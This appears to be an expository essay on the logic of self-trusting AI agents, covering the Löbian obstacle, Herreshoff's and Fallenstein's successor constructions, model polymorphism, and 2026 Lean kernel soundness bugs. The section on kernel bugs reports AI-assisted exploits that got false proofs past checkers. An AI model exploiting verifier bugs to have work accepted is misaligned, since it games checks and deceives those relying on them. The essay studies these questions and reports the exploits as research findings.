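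They did so by building a model in which each symbol means what it means outside. One example is the sentence "for every t, 0 is not t + 1". An embedding sends each outer number to its own element of the model, called its copy. The model interprets the inner symbol for "+ 1" as a function that sends the copy of each number n to the copy of n + 1, so the inner expression "t + 1" denotes the copy of t + 1. Since different numbers have different copies, the inner formula "0 is not t + 1" is true in the model exactly when 0 is not t + 1. A further step handles "for every t". A program works through φ in this way, from its smallest parts upwards, and finally proves that φ is true in the model if and only if φ.

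This equivalence plays the same role as True(φ) ↔ φ in the soundness proof for PA. If inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in every model, including this one, so φ holds. As with PA, there is no single theorem for all φ. The program writes a separate proof for each φ it receives. If φ is false, the theorem implies that inner HOL does not prove it. Fallenstein and Kumar also obtained the uniform version.

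To have room for such a model, they assume a type that is strongly inaccessible and larger than HOL's type of individuals. Strongly inaccessible means that the type is uncountable, larger than the power set of any smaller set, and not the union of fewer, smaller sets. If ZF is consistent, it can't prove that a set this large exists, so they assume much more than Harrison did. They acknowledge that a model of HOL requires less, but chose this assumption because set theorists have long studied it. Only outer HOL can use this assumption, which it needs to show that inner HOL's proofs are trustworthy. Those proofs may use only the ordinary axioms of HOL. A system that has to approve its own replacement repeatedly also needs what Fallenstein and Kumar call model polymorphism.

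### Bugs in real kernels

Lean's developers fixed a series of faults in the summer of 2026 and describe them in the Lean Language Reference's notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) and *Lean 4.33.1* (2026). Nanoda, in the last column, is an independent version of Lean's kernel.

| Release | Fault | What failed | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Kernel let through definitions with stray variables | Program | Lean's recommended procedure for dishonest proofs was safe |
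| 28 July | Kernel did not check some arguments of nested data types | Program | Nanoda did not have the bug |
| 21 August | Kernel misjudged whether some expressions were propositions | Program | Nanoda had the same bug |
| 21 August | Stored answers about equality depended on the order of the questions | Program | Nanoda caught the false proofs |
| 21 August | A counter overflowed and corrupted memory | Machine | Nanoda was safe |
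| 21 August | Older versions of an arithmetic library gave wrong results | Machine | Kernels without the library were safe |

None of these was a flaw in Lean's logic. The kernel bugs allowed proofs that the logic does not, and several let an attacker prove a contradiction. In late July someone used the nested-type bug, with help from AI, to publish a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about numbers. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a short proof of a contradiction was reported three days later, and the fix came an hour after that report.

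The equality bug shows how hard such faults are to spot. The kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal never accepts a false equality, but it sometimes misses a true one. The kernel had been combining results, so once it had found a = b and b = c, it also accepted a = c. That inference is valid, but it meant the test could reject a = c and later accept it. A crafted input exploited this change to build a definition with inconsistent parts and derive a contradiction from it.

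Memory corruption is different because even a perfect proof about the kernel's source code would not have ruled it out. Only a project whose proof extends to machine code, like Candle, covers such faults. A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that appeared in September also came from a fault outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces it to a low-level function for cutting up text strings.

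The usual defence is to run several kernels, on the grounds that, as the Hindustan Times puts it, a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. The table gives this some support, but the bug about propositions was present in two. Independent kernels can share mistakes because they implement the same algorithms. Carneiro deliberately kept Lean4Lean close to the C++ code, and most of the bugs he found while formalising it were in both. Lean's developers write that they "believe" Lean4Lean does not have the bug about propositions. With a finished proof that Lean4Lean follows the logic, they would have known whether it does.

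Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, thought people worried too much about soundness bugs in theorem provers. In a mailing-list discussion with Schmalz and others, he wrote that he had never seen work spoilt by such bugs, but had seen many pieces spoilt by unrealistic models. He is probably still right about proofs that people write in good faith, since an honest author is unlikely to stumble on a false proof that needs a carefully crafted definition. His view is less reassuring when the proofs come from a program that searches for anything the checker will accept. OpenAI's internal models produced working exploits for two of the August kernel bugs.

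## What goes wrong when an agent relies on a successor that reasons as it does?

To install a new checker, Milawa only has to prove that the old checker could have accepted every theorem the new one accepts. It doesn't have to prove that those theorems are true. An agent that builds another agent has to prove more, because the second agent will act on its theorems and the first needs to know that those actions will turn out well.

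Some models of rational agents, such as Marcus Hutter's AIXI, are built on the assumption that the agent's future versions will choose actions that maximise expected utility. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, instead treat an agent's future versions as part of its environment, so the agent has to convince itself that they will behave well. Their model is close to one by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, but it runs into a difficulty that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already described in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A "tiling" agent approves the construction of an agent much like itself, which approves another, like tiles repeating across a floor.

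### An agent that acts only on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent has a goal G and reasons in a system T, which contains PA and some facts about the agent's surroundings. If the agent does nothing, a harmless default outcome D follows. An act b is safe if doing b leads to G or to D, and Safe(b) is the sentence that expresses this in T. The agent does b only if it has proved Safe(b) in T.

For example, suppose there are two registers, memory cells that each hold a number. G is that the two numbers sum to 8 and multiply to 12, and D is that both registers stay empty. For an act b that writes two numbers, Safe(b) then reduces to an arithmetic claim about those numbers. An agent that thinks of 2 and 6 can prove the claim by calculation, so it may write them. If T is consistent, the agent will never prove the claim for 3 and 5, because their product is 15.

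Suppose the agent (the parent) could also build a second agent (its successor) and leave the search to it. As with any other action, the parent must first prove that building the successor is safe.

### What the parent has to prove

Let the successor have the same goal as the parent, reason in the same system T and follow the same rule for acting. The parent can read the successor's code. The natural proof that building it is safe goes like this:

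| Line | The parent proves in T | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the parent builds the successor, the successor does some act b or does nothing | The successor's code |
| 2 | If the successor does nothing, D holds | D is the default |
| 3 | For every b, if the successor does b, then □_T Safe(b) | The successor's code, which checks a proof before acting |
| 4 | For every b, □_T Safe(b) → Safe(b) | Uniform soundness schema for T |
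| 5 | For every b, if the successor does b, then Safe(b) | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | For every b, if the successor does b, then G or D holds | Line 5 and the meaning of "safe" |
| 7 | If the parent builds the successor, G or D holds | Lines 1, 2 and 6 |

Line 3 may take a lot of work to prove, but the projects in the last section proved facts of this kind about programs. Only line 4 needs the soundness schema. There the parent infers "b is safe" from "the successor has a proof that b is safe".

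If T proves line 4, then by Löb's theorem it also proves the sentence "every act is safe". T can prove that if it proves this sentence, then it proves of each act that the act is safe. Combined with line 4, this gives T the ordinary soundness schema for that single sentence, which is what Löb's theorem requires. In the register example, T would prove that any two numbers sum to 8 and multiply to 12, so T would be inconsistent.

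Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares find it in a slightly different agent. This agent has a fallback action for every situation and a component that suggests alternatives but is not fully trusted. It follows a suggestion only if the suggestion comes with a proof in T that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. In that setting, a system that proved line 4 for itself would also prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, which would mean that no policy is worse than the fallback.

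The designers of such an agent have a simple argument that it never does worse than its fallback action. The agent takes either the fallback or an action that T proves is at least as good, and the designers believe that what T proves is true. Fallenstein and Soares want the agent to be able to justify a successor of the same design by the same argument. But the argument assumes that T is sound, which the agent cannot prove, though the designers may believe it on other grounds.

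An agent cannot avoid the obstacle by leaving its code alone. Fallenstein and Soares treat a decision not to change as choosing an identical successor. If the agent has to justify its own continued operation in this way, it also needs line 4 to do so.

They apply the argument to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that rewriting is better than carrying on. A Gödel machine that reasons in T cannot show that a new machine using T would be reliable. It also cannot show that carrying on would be worse, because it cannot rule out that T is inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, so the existing machine might come across a proof that recommends the best possible policy and adopt it by luck. Unless the machine can rule this out, it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

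### Why the parent cannot check the proofs first

In the register example, the parent can get around line 4. The successor's search is an ordinary calculation, so the parent can run it, see that it ends with 2 and 6, and prove that building the successor is safe. But by then the parent has found the numbers and no longer needs the successor.

The same is true of any successor whose acts the parent can work out in advance. MIRI's *New report* (2015) makes the general point that an agent able to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The parent therefore has to reason about those actions more abstractly. This is the Vingean principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, studies how such reasoning could be reliable even when the successor is far more intelligent than its parent.

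People already reason like this about machines. Arbital's wiki entry *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess program that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers didn't know which moves it would make, but they had good reason to believe the moves would be aimed at winning, because they knew how it searched through possible continuations.

Because of the principle, the successor's acts appear in the table only under "for every b". The parent may prove that the successor will check a proof before any act, but it may not rely on knowing which act or which proof. Without this restriction, the parent could sometimes replace line 4 with a list of particular cases, just as someone who has a proof in hand doesn't need the soundness schema.

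The parent can avoid line 4 and still build a useful successor, but each way of doing so restricts the successor. In the register example, the parent could build a successor that adds and multiplies its two numbers before writing them. T proves that this calculation gives the right answer, so the parent doesn't have to trust the successor's proofs. This works only for goals that a finite calculation can settle before the successor acts. If G is that a reactor never overheats, no finite calculation can check every future time one by one, so the successor needs a general argument.

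The parent could also limit the size of the proofs that the successor may act on. PA proves reflection for proofs up to any fixed size, so line 4 becomes provable. But Friedman's bound implies that the parent's proof must get longer as the limit rises. The successor also has to ignore any proof it finds that is over the limit.

As a third restriction, Weaver suggests letting the second agent think but not act. It would report theorems to the first agent, which would make every decision. A machine that modifies itself could do something similar by putting parts of its code off limits. The restriction makes the problem much easier, as we will see, but the first agent can never hand over control to something better.

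### Every chain of successors is finite

Line 4 is unprovable when the parent and the successor use the same system. If the parent reasons in T+1 and the successor in T, the parent has the uniform soundness schema for T among its axioms, so it can prove line 4, and the rest of the table follows. The successor can then build its own successor only if that one reasons in a system weaker than T.

In general, a parent that reasons in T+α can approve a successor that reasons in T+β if β is smaller than α. It cannot do so by this argument if β is equal to or larger than α. T+β then proves everything T+α proves, so a proof in T+α that T+β is sound would also show that T+α is consistent. If T+α is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

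Fallenstein and Soares describe an initial agent that reasons in T+7, where T is ZFC. It can rewrite itself to use the weaker system T+6, then T+5, and so on. After seven rewrites it reasons in plain ZFC and cannot justify an eighth in the same way. This happens even though all eight systems are consistent, provided that ZFC is consistent with the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal.

Starting with an infinite ordinal doesn't help. A parent in T+ω can approve a successor in T+1000 or T+1,000,000, but it has to choose some finite number, which then limits how many more generations there can be. Starting with a larger ordinal allows more generations before the ordinal becomes finite, but it eventually does, because a descending sequence of ordinals cannot go on forever. Every Goodstein sequence reaches 0 for the same reason.

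Each generation can also prove less mathematics than its parent. Suppose G is the statement that a certain program always stops. The program takes any starting number from the user and runs Goodstein's process on it. A parent in PA+1 can prove G, so it is allowed to install the program. Its successor in PA cannot prove G, so it is not allowed to install the same program, even though the program is just as good as before. A parent usually builds a successor to improve on itself, but this method guarantees that the successor's logic is weaker. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that avoid the descent, though both have drawbacks.

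### Four smaller problems of trust

Delegation is the hardest case of a more general problem. Weaver describes four simpler cases, mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. In each, an agent is allowed to act once it has proved some condition, but it proves only something that seems just as good.

| Problem | What the agent has proved | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic trust | □_T φ, from an assistant's report | φ |
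| Reflective trust | □_T φ, by showing that its own search would succeed | φ |
| Reflectively coherent trust | ∀n □_T φ(n) | ∀n φ(n) |
| Disjunctive trust | φ ∨ □_T φ | φ |

The first is the case of M and its assistant M′ from the beginning.

In the second case, the agent works alone. It has proved that one of its procedures would write out a proof of φ, but running that procedure would take far too long. The agent knows that it could prove φ but still isn't allowed to act on φ. Weaver concludes that such an agent cannot trust even itself.

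Goodstein's theorem illustrates the third problem. Let G(m) again mean "the sequence from m reaches 0". An agent that reasons in PA can prove ∀m □_PA G(m) but not ∀m G(m). If it must prove the second sentence before it acts, more time or memory would not enable it to act.

In the fourth problem, in a form that Cameron Freer suggested to Weaver, the agent has proved that φ is true or provable. It is allowed to act if φ is true, but it cannot conclude that φ is true from the assumption that φ is provable. The agent may not know which of the two holds, so it may be unable to justify acting.

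This happens when φ is Con(T). T proves Con(T) ∨ □_T Con(T), because if T is inconsistent, it proves everything, including Con(T). But if T is sound, it proves neither half. By Gödel's second theorem, it doesn't prove Con(T), so □_T Con(T) is false and a sound system cannot prove it.

### Letting "φ is provable" license what φ licenses

An obvious repair is to leave T as it is and change the rule for acting, so that whenever φ licenses an act, □_T φ licenses it too. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the agent never has to prove □_T φ → φ.

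The rule solves the first two problems. An assistant's report gives the agent □_T φ, and so does a proof that the agent's own search would succeed. In both cases the agent can now act without seeing the proof of φ.

As with Milawa, the consistency of T is not enough to make the rule safe. If an agent reasoned in S (PA plus ¬Con(PA)), the rule would allow it to do anything, because S proves that every sentence has a proof. Before designers give an agent this rule, they have to judge that T is sound, or at least that it proves no false claims about which proofs exist.

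If T is sound, the relaxed rule only saves effort, because whenever T proves □_T φ, an agent with unlimited time could have found a proof of φ and acted under the original rule. This explains why the rule helps with naturalistic and reflective trust, where a proof exists but the agent can't obtain or read it. In the other two problems, there may be no proof to find.

In the Goodstein example, the agent has ∀m □_PA G(m), with the provability formula inside "for all". The relaxed rule requires □_PA ∀m G(m), with the provability formula outside, which is false. In the disjunctive example, the agent would need to prove either Con(T) or □_T Con(T), and a sound T proves neither. It makes no difference if □_T □_T φ, □_T □_T □_T φ and so on also count as licences, because a sound T proves one of these only if it proves φ.

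Building a successor fails for the same reason. Without the soundness schema, the parent gets only as far as line 3, that for every b, if the successor does b, then □_T Safe(b). The relaxed rule removes the provability formula only from the front of a whole sentence, and here the formula comes after "for every" and "if". The parent could use the rule if it proved that "building the successor is safe" is provable in T, but a sound T proves this only if it already proves that building the successor is safe. Weaver describes this as the difference between accepting a second agent's judgement about one particular action and affirming in advance every judgement it might make.

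Weaver rejects a broader rule that ignores the provability formula wherever it occurs. Under this rule, an agent could treat any sentence that becomes φ when every □_T is deleted as permission to do whatever φ permits. This would cover the third and fourth problems, and it would turn line 3 into line 5. But deleting the formula can turn a true sentence into a false one, so the agent could act on a falsehood even though everything it had proved was true. For example, PA proves "if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves 0=1", which is Gödel's second theorem for PA. After the deletion, this becomes "if Con(PA), then 0=1", which means that PA is inconsistent.

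Adding a truth predicate to T doesn't solve the disjunctive problem either. The agent could then argue that φ is true in both cases, but only if the proof of φ uses the original system. Once the agent uses the truth predicate, it is working in a larger system, and by Löb's theorem it cannot generally infer φ from the existence of a proof in that larger system.

### How far the model applies to real agents

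Yudkowsky and Herreshoff meant their model to isolate a difficulty, and did not predict that the difficulty would block real AI systems. No practical agent waits for a proof before every act, and the lack of a proof that its successor is safe does not stop an agent that doesn't require one. In its summary of the later work, MIRI also calls it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. It defends the model as the best formal account then available of reasoning abstractly about a successor. In its view, standard expected utility theory does not satisfy the Vingean principle.

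Fallenstein and Soares agree that it is unrealistic for an agent to reason about the physical world by formal logic, but they give two reasons to study the case. The first is that logic is a natural tool for reasoning about the source code of a future version of the agent, and an agent that wanted very high confidence in some property of that code would probably use it. The developers of the verified proof checkers used formal proof for this purpose. Their work also shows that many useful properties of a program, such as whether it follows its specification, can be proved without line 4. The obstacle arises only when the property to be proved is that whatever the program concludes is true.

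Their second reason, which is less certain, is that agents that do not rely on proofs will probably run into similar problems. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. *Understanding Trust* sketches some basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

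## Can a chain of successors trust one another without growing weaker?

An agent that reasons in PA+7 can justify only seven rewrites, because each successor must use a system with a smaller number after the plus sign. We could try to avoid this limit by letting the numbers rise. For every n, let T(n) be PA plus the uniform soundness schema for T(n+1). Each system's axioms refer to the next system, but the diagonal construction allows this definition. A parent in T(0) could then approve a successor in T(1), which could approve one in T(2), and so on without end.

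### Proofs that move up the sequence

Unfortunately, all these systems are inconsistent. They have the same form, so a proof in T(0) ought to have a counterpart in T(1) that relies on the soundness of T(2) wherever the original relies on the soundness of T(1). If PA can prove that there is always such a counterpart, then T(0) proves that T(1) proves everything T(0) does. T(0) also proves that whatever T(1) proves is true. T(0) therefore proves its own soundness schema, so by Löb's theorem it proves every sentence.

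To see that PA can prove this, let C be the sentence "for every n, T(n+1) proves everything that T(n) proves", and suppose that PA proves C. T(n+1) contains PA, so it also proves C. Now take any axiom of T(n), such as "if T(n+1) proves φ, then φ". T(n+1) can derive it because, by C, if T(n+1) proves φ, then so does T(n+2), and by the axioms of T(n+1), if T(n+2) proves φ, then φ. So T(n+1) proves all the axioms of T(n), and C holds. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □_PA C → C. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.

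### Herreshoff's repair

Marcello Herreshoff found a way to block the translation, which he and Yudkowsky published in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of 0=1 in ZF". T(n) is now PA plus the following axiom for each formula φ(x):

ψ(n) → ∀x(□_T(n+1) φ(x) → φ(x))

From here on, we assume that ZF is consistent. Then every ψ(n) is true, and PA can prove each one by decoding n and checking it. T(0) proves ψ(0), which gives it the whole schema for T(1). T(1) proves ψ(1), which gives it the schema for T(2), and so on. But PA can't prove that ψ(n) holds for all n, because that statement is Con(ZF). The argument for C fails because it must work for an arbitrary n. If n+1 coded a contradiction in ZF, the new axioms of T(n+1) would have no effect, and T(n+1) would be no stronger than PA.

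Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proved the new systems consistent by using a truth predicate for PA's language. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) gives a shorter argument for a very similar sequence that Albert Visser devised, and the same argument works for Herreshoff's sequence.

We work in ZF and suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Let m be the smallest number that codes a contradiction in ZF. Then T(m) has the same theorems as PA. Since ψ holds for all smaller numbers, T(m−1) is PA+1, T(m−2) is PA+2, and so on down to T(0), which is PA+m. ZF can define truth for arithmetic, so it proves that PA+m is sound for every m. T(0) is therefore consistent.

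So ZF proves that if ZF is inconsistent, then T(0) is consistent, or equivalently, that if T(0) is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent. Suppose T(0) were inconsistent. ZF would prove this, since the derivation of the contradiction can be checked line by line, and would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. So T(0) is consistent. T(0) also proves Con(T(1)), and any universal claim that a consistent system proves is true if a computer can check each of its instances, so T(1) is consistent. The same argument then shows that T(2) is consistent, and so on.

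The systems get weaker along the sequence. T(0) proves everything that T(1) proves, and it also proves Con(T(1)), which T(1) does not. But no T(n) is weaker than PA+ω. Every T(n) proves the soundness schema for a system that contains PA, so every T(n) contains PA+1. Then every T(n) proves the schema for a system that contains PA+1, so every T(n) contains PA+2, and so on for each finite stage. The agent in every generation can therefore prove Goodstein's theorem.

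### A false theorem about set theory

The drawback is that T(0) proves that ZF is inconsistent. Let U(n) be T(n) with Con(ZF) added as an axiom. The condition ψ(n) then holds for every n. If U(n+1) proves φ, then T(n+1) proves Con(ZF) → φ. U(n) has the soundness schema for T(n+1), so it can infer Con(ZF) → φ, and then φ. So each U(n) proves the soundness schema for U(n+1), and PA can prove this for all n at once. The systems U(n) are therefore inconsistent for the same reason as the simple sequence. Since adding Con(ZF) to T(n) produces a contradiction, T(n) proves ¬Con(ZF).

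Every agent in the chain would therefore reason in a system like S (PA plus ¬Con(PA)), which is consistent but proves a false existence claim. An agent whose goal is to install a program that eventually stops could install one that searches for a contradiction in ZF, because T(0) proves that the program will find one and stop. The program would actually run forever. This fault does less harm when the goal is that something never happens. A consistent system that proves "the reactor never overheats" is right, provided that a computer can check each moment separately.

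Basing the condition on a system weaker than ZF doesn't obviously help. Suppose ψ(n) were "n does not code a proof of 0=1 in PA". By the same argument, T(0) would prove that PA is inconsistent. But T(0) also proves the soundness of T(1), which contains PA, so it would also prove Con(PA) and be inconsistent. The condition therefore has to concern a system whose consistency T(0) can't prove, and T(0) then proves that system inconsistent.

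Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also claimed that the construction allows the step from "each case is provable" to "every case holds". This claim is false if "provable" means provable in T(0), because Weaver's argument against such a step applies to any consistent system that contains PA and has computable axioms, including T(0).

The claim is true if "provable" means provable in T(1), because the step is then the soundness schema for T(1) in Feferman's form. This covers the Goodstein example, since the PA proofs of the separate cases are also proofs in T(1). A parent can generalise from what its successor could prove in each case, but not from what the parent itself could prove.

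### Which endless chains exist?

Haim Gaifman asked whether there is a computable sequence of consistent systems in which each proves the consistency of the next. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently found that there is. In *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (2018), Pakhomov and Walsh studied what happens when each system has to prove something stronger about the next.

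Their results use two conditions that are stronger than consistency but weaker than soundness. Let R be any relation that a computer can check. A system is 1-consistent if all its theorems of the form "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)" are true. It is 2-consistent if all its theorems of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z, R(x, y, z)" are true. Łełyk and Walsh give an equivalent definition of 2-consistency that is easier to use, which is that the system does not contradict any true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)".

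| The systems are | Each system proves that the next is | Computable sequence? | Result due to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Consistent | Exists | Friedman, Smoryński, Solovay |
| Consistent | Consistent, and PA proves that this holds all along the sequence | Impossible | Friedman, Smoryński, Solovay |
| 1-consistent | 1-consistent | Exists | Pakhomov and Walsh |
| 2-consistent | 2-consistent | Impossible | Pakhomov and Walsh |

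The Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay results are about systems containing PA. Pakhomov and Walsh stated theirs for systems containing elementary arithmetic, using a slightly non-standard provability formula. Łełyk and Walsh point out that, with the standard formula, the impossibility result needs one more principle, which PA proves.

The impossibility in the second row has a short proof from Löb's theorem. Let B be the sentence "every system in the sequence is inconsistent", and suppose that PA proves B. Then each system proves that the next is inconsistent. Each system also proves that the next is consistent, so every system is inconsistent and B holds. So PA proves □_PA B → B, and by Löb's theorem it proves B.

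Pakhomov and Walsh's impossibility proof works by removing the first system from the sequence. Let E be the sentence "there is a computable sequence of systems containing PA, the first of which is 2-consistent, in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next". Working in PA plus E, let T(0), T(1), T(2), ... be such a sequence. Each system from T(1) onwards proves the 2-consistency of the next. This claim is true and has the form "for every n there is a proof", so adding it to T(0), which is 2-consistent, creates no contradiction. T(0) also proves that T(1) is 2-consistent. T(0) plus the claim therefore proves that the shortened sequence T(1), T(2), ... has all the required properties, and so proves E.

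This argument uses only PA plus E, and it shows that PA plus E is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA plus E is therefore inconsistent. So PA refutes E, and no such sequence exists.

Herreshoff's sequence escapes both impossibility results. PA can't prove that each T(n) proves the consistency of the next system, because it would need ψ(n) for every n. The systems are also not 1-consistent, since they all prove ¬Con(ZF). T(0) proves that some n codes a contradiction in ZF, and that for this n, T(n) is only PA and can't prove the consistency of the next system. T(0) therefore refutes the true claim that each system proves the next one consistent, so the proof step that adds this claim to T(0) fails. Łełyk and Walsh observe the same of Visser's sequence.

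A sound system is 2-consistent, and the uniform soundness schema for a system implies its 2-consistency. So there is no computable sequence of sound systems in which each proves the uniform soundness schema for the next. An endless chain of successors therefore requires either accepting systems that prove falsehoods, as Herreshoff did, or letting each parent prove something weaker than the schema.

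Pakhomov and Walsh's sequence of 1-consistent systems combines both options in a milder form. The nth system is elementary arithmetic with a two-part axiom. The first part states that some number p codes a proof, in a certain fragment of PA, of a false existence claim. The second states that elementary arithmetic is still sound for "for every x there is a y" sentences after we add soundness for such sentences to it p − n times. The first part is false, because the fragment is sound, but the axiom implies no false sentence of the form "for every x there is a y". Both "the reactor never overheats" and "the program stops on every input" have this form. An agent whose goals all have this form would lose little by using these systems, though Pakhomov and Walsh were not concerned with agents.

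A similar limit applies even to sequences that are not computable. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* also considers systems that quantify over sets of numbers and are right about all claims that begin "for every set of numbers". There is no endless sequence of such systems, computable or not, in which each proves that the next is right about all these claims. *Incompleteness and Jump Hierarchies* (2019) notes another way to prove this. Logicians measure such a system by an ordinal, the least upper bound of the well-orderings that it can prove to be well-ordered. An endless sequence of systems would give an endless descending sequence of ordinals, which is impossible. The agents that reason in T+α run out of successors for the same reason.

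For 2-consistency, *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) asks whether a sequence exists that a program can compute only in the limit, by giving answers that it may later correct a finite number of times. According to Łełyk and Walsh, one exists if the program only has to decide whether a given sentence is an axiom of T(n), but none exists if the program has to name, for each n, another program that lists the axioms of T(n), and each system has to prove that its successor has such a program. The negative result is the relevant one for agents, because a parent has to write its successor's code.

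### Fallenstein's unspecified number

In Herreshoff's systems, trust would end at the smallest number that codes a contradiction in ZF, and the agents can't prove which number that is. Benja Fallenstein's construction, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present alongside their own, keeps an unknown end point without claiming that ZF is inconsistent.

Add a new constant κ to the language of PA. The system T_κ has the axioms of PA, with induction for formulas that contain κ, and the following axiom for each formula φ(x):

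κ > 0 → ∀x(□_T_κ φ(x) → φ⁻(x))

Here φ⁻(x) is φ(x) with κ − 1 in place of κ. The axiom means that if κ is positive and T_κ proves a statement about κ, then the same statement is true of κ − 1. The axiom refers to T_κ itself, so the parent and all its successors can use the same system.

We can show by induction that the axioms are true of the ordinary numbers whatever value κ has. If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 is false, so the new axioms are trivially true. Suppose all the axioms are true when κ is n. Then everything T_κ proves is also true when κ is n. If κ is n + 1 and T_κ proves φ(x), the new axiom requires φ(x) to be true with n in place of κ, which it is. So the axioms are also true when κ is n + 1.

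Unlike Herreshoff's systems, T_κ therefore proves no false sentence of arithmetic. It also proves no sentence of arithmetic that PA doesn't already prove. If we replace κ with 0 throughout a proof in T_κ, each new axiom becomes a conditional that begins "if 0 > 0", and PA proves every such conditional. A conclusion that doesn't mention κ is unchanged by the replacement, so PA proves it too. The theorems about chains do not exclude T_κ, because it proves its own soundness only on the condition that κ > 0, and it can't prove that condition.

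To use T_κ, an agent needs a standard of safety that counts steps. It does an act only if it has proved in T_κ that the act is safe for κ steps. Being safe for 0 steps requires nothing. The parent can then approve a successor that follows the same rule:

| Line | The parent proves in T_κ | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If κ = 0, building the successor is safe for κ steps | Nothing to show |
| 2 | If the successor does b, then T_κ proves "b is safe for κ steps" | The successor's code |
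| 3 | If κ > 0 and the successor does b, then b is safe for κ − 1 steps | Line 2 and the new axiom |
| 4 | If κ > 0, building the successor is safe for κ steps | Building takes one step, and line 3 covers the rest |
| 5 | Building the successor is safe for κ steps | Lines 1 and 4 |

The successor can repeat this argument for its own successor, and so can every later generation. From outside the system, we can conclude that the theorems of T_κ hold for every value of κ, so an act that the agent has proved safe for κ steps is safe for any number of steps.

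The agent can't draw this conclusion. A proof about an unspecified number holds for every number if it assumes nothing about that number, but T_κ has axioms about κ, so the inference is not valid in T_κ. To justify it, the agent would have to prove that T_κ is sound for every value of κ, as we did in the induction above.

The agent also can't find out much about κ. Whatever T_κ proves about κ has to be true of every number, so the agent can't prove that κ is positive, even or below 10¹⁰⁰. It can prove conditional statements, such as "if κ > 0, then PA is consistent" and "if κ > 1, then PA+1 is consistent". The designers can't solve this by choosing a value for κ. If they added κ = 10 as an axiom and let the new axioms cover proofs that use it, the system would prove κ = 10 and therefore also κ − 1 = 10, which is a contradiction.

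This makes it hard to interpret κ as something the agent believes in. κ can't be the number of steps left before some event, because the agent could then learn something about it. I think κ is best understood as a device for writing proofs whose conclusions hold for every number, although the agent can't prove that they do.

The conditional statements are still useful. T_κ proves that if κ > 0, then every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. This statement requires nothing when κ = 0, so an agent could accept it as permission to install the Goodstein program from the last section. Its successors could do the same because they all reason in T_κ, whereas the parent in the earlier example reasoned in PA+1 and its successor in PA.

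### Model polymorphism

Fallenstein and Kumar adapted this idea to higher-order logic as model polymorphism. Their basic HOL4 principle justifies only one generation, because the inner proofs can't assume the strongly inaccessible type that outer HOL relies on. With two strongly inaccessible types, one larger than the other, outer HOL can trust proofs that assume one, and with three it can trust proofs that assume two. The number of types drops by one at each step, like the index in the descent from T+7 to T+6.

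To avoid fixing the number, they use a variable, t. Their assumption LCA(t) means roughly that there are t strongly inaccessible sets of increasing size. Safe(t, v) means that a program v, along with any later versions that it permits, behaves safely for t updates. Their software proves the following for every v:

If HOL proves "for every t, LCA(t) implies Safe(t, v)", then for every t, LCA(t+1) implies Safe(t, v).

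One example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. The simplest precaution is to require a proof that the new version is safe until the next replacement, and to forbid changes to the replacement mechanism. The developers then have to trust the mechanism only once. Model polymorphism also allows new versions to change the mechanism. The system installs a version v only if it comes with a proof of "for every t, LCA(t) implies Safe(t, v)".

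Let v₀ be the initial system. The developers first check Safe(0, v₀), which covers everything except replacement. To show that v₀ is safe for t + 1 updates, they must also show that any version it installs is safe for t updates. The principle lets them do this if they assume LCA(t+1). Trusting the new version's proof uses up one inaccessible set, but the new version also has to be safe for one fewer update, so the number of inaccessible sets still matches the number of updates. LCA(t+1) therefore implies Safe(t+1, v₀). The developers of the new version can use the same argument for the versions that it will install.

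The variable t has a clearer meaning than κ because it counts sets that may or may not exist. But to conclude that v₀ is safe for any number of updates, the developers have to assume LCA(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that this holds in a suitable model if there is a Mahlo cardinal, an assumption much stronger than the existence of a single inaccessible cardinal but not uncommon in set theory. The name "model polymorphism" comes from their proof, which may use a different model of inner HOL for each t.

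In 2015, the software could produce this theorem in HOL4 for any property Safe that doesn't involve type variables. Fallenstein and Kumar left building a self-modifying system with it for future work. They also proposed a version of HOL that could replace its own proof checker, as Milawa does, but only after a proof that everything the new checker accepts is true. They wanted to compare this with Milawa's approach in practice.

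### The procrastination paradox

In 2013, Yudkowsky described a problem for agents that trust their successors too readily. Suppose an agent's only goal is for someone to press a certain button, no matter when. At each step, the current agent can press the button or leave it to a successor with the same goal and code. The agent leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it, and otherwise presses it.

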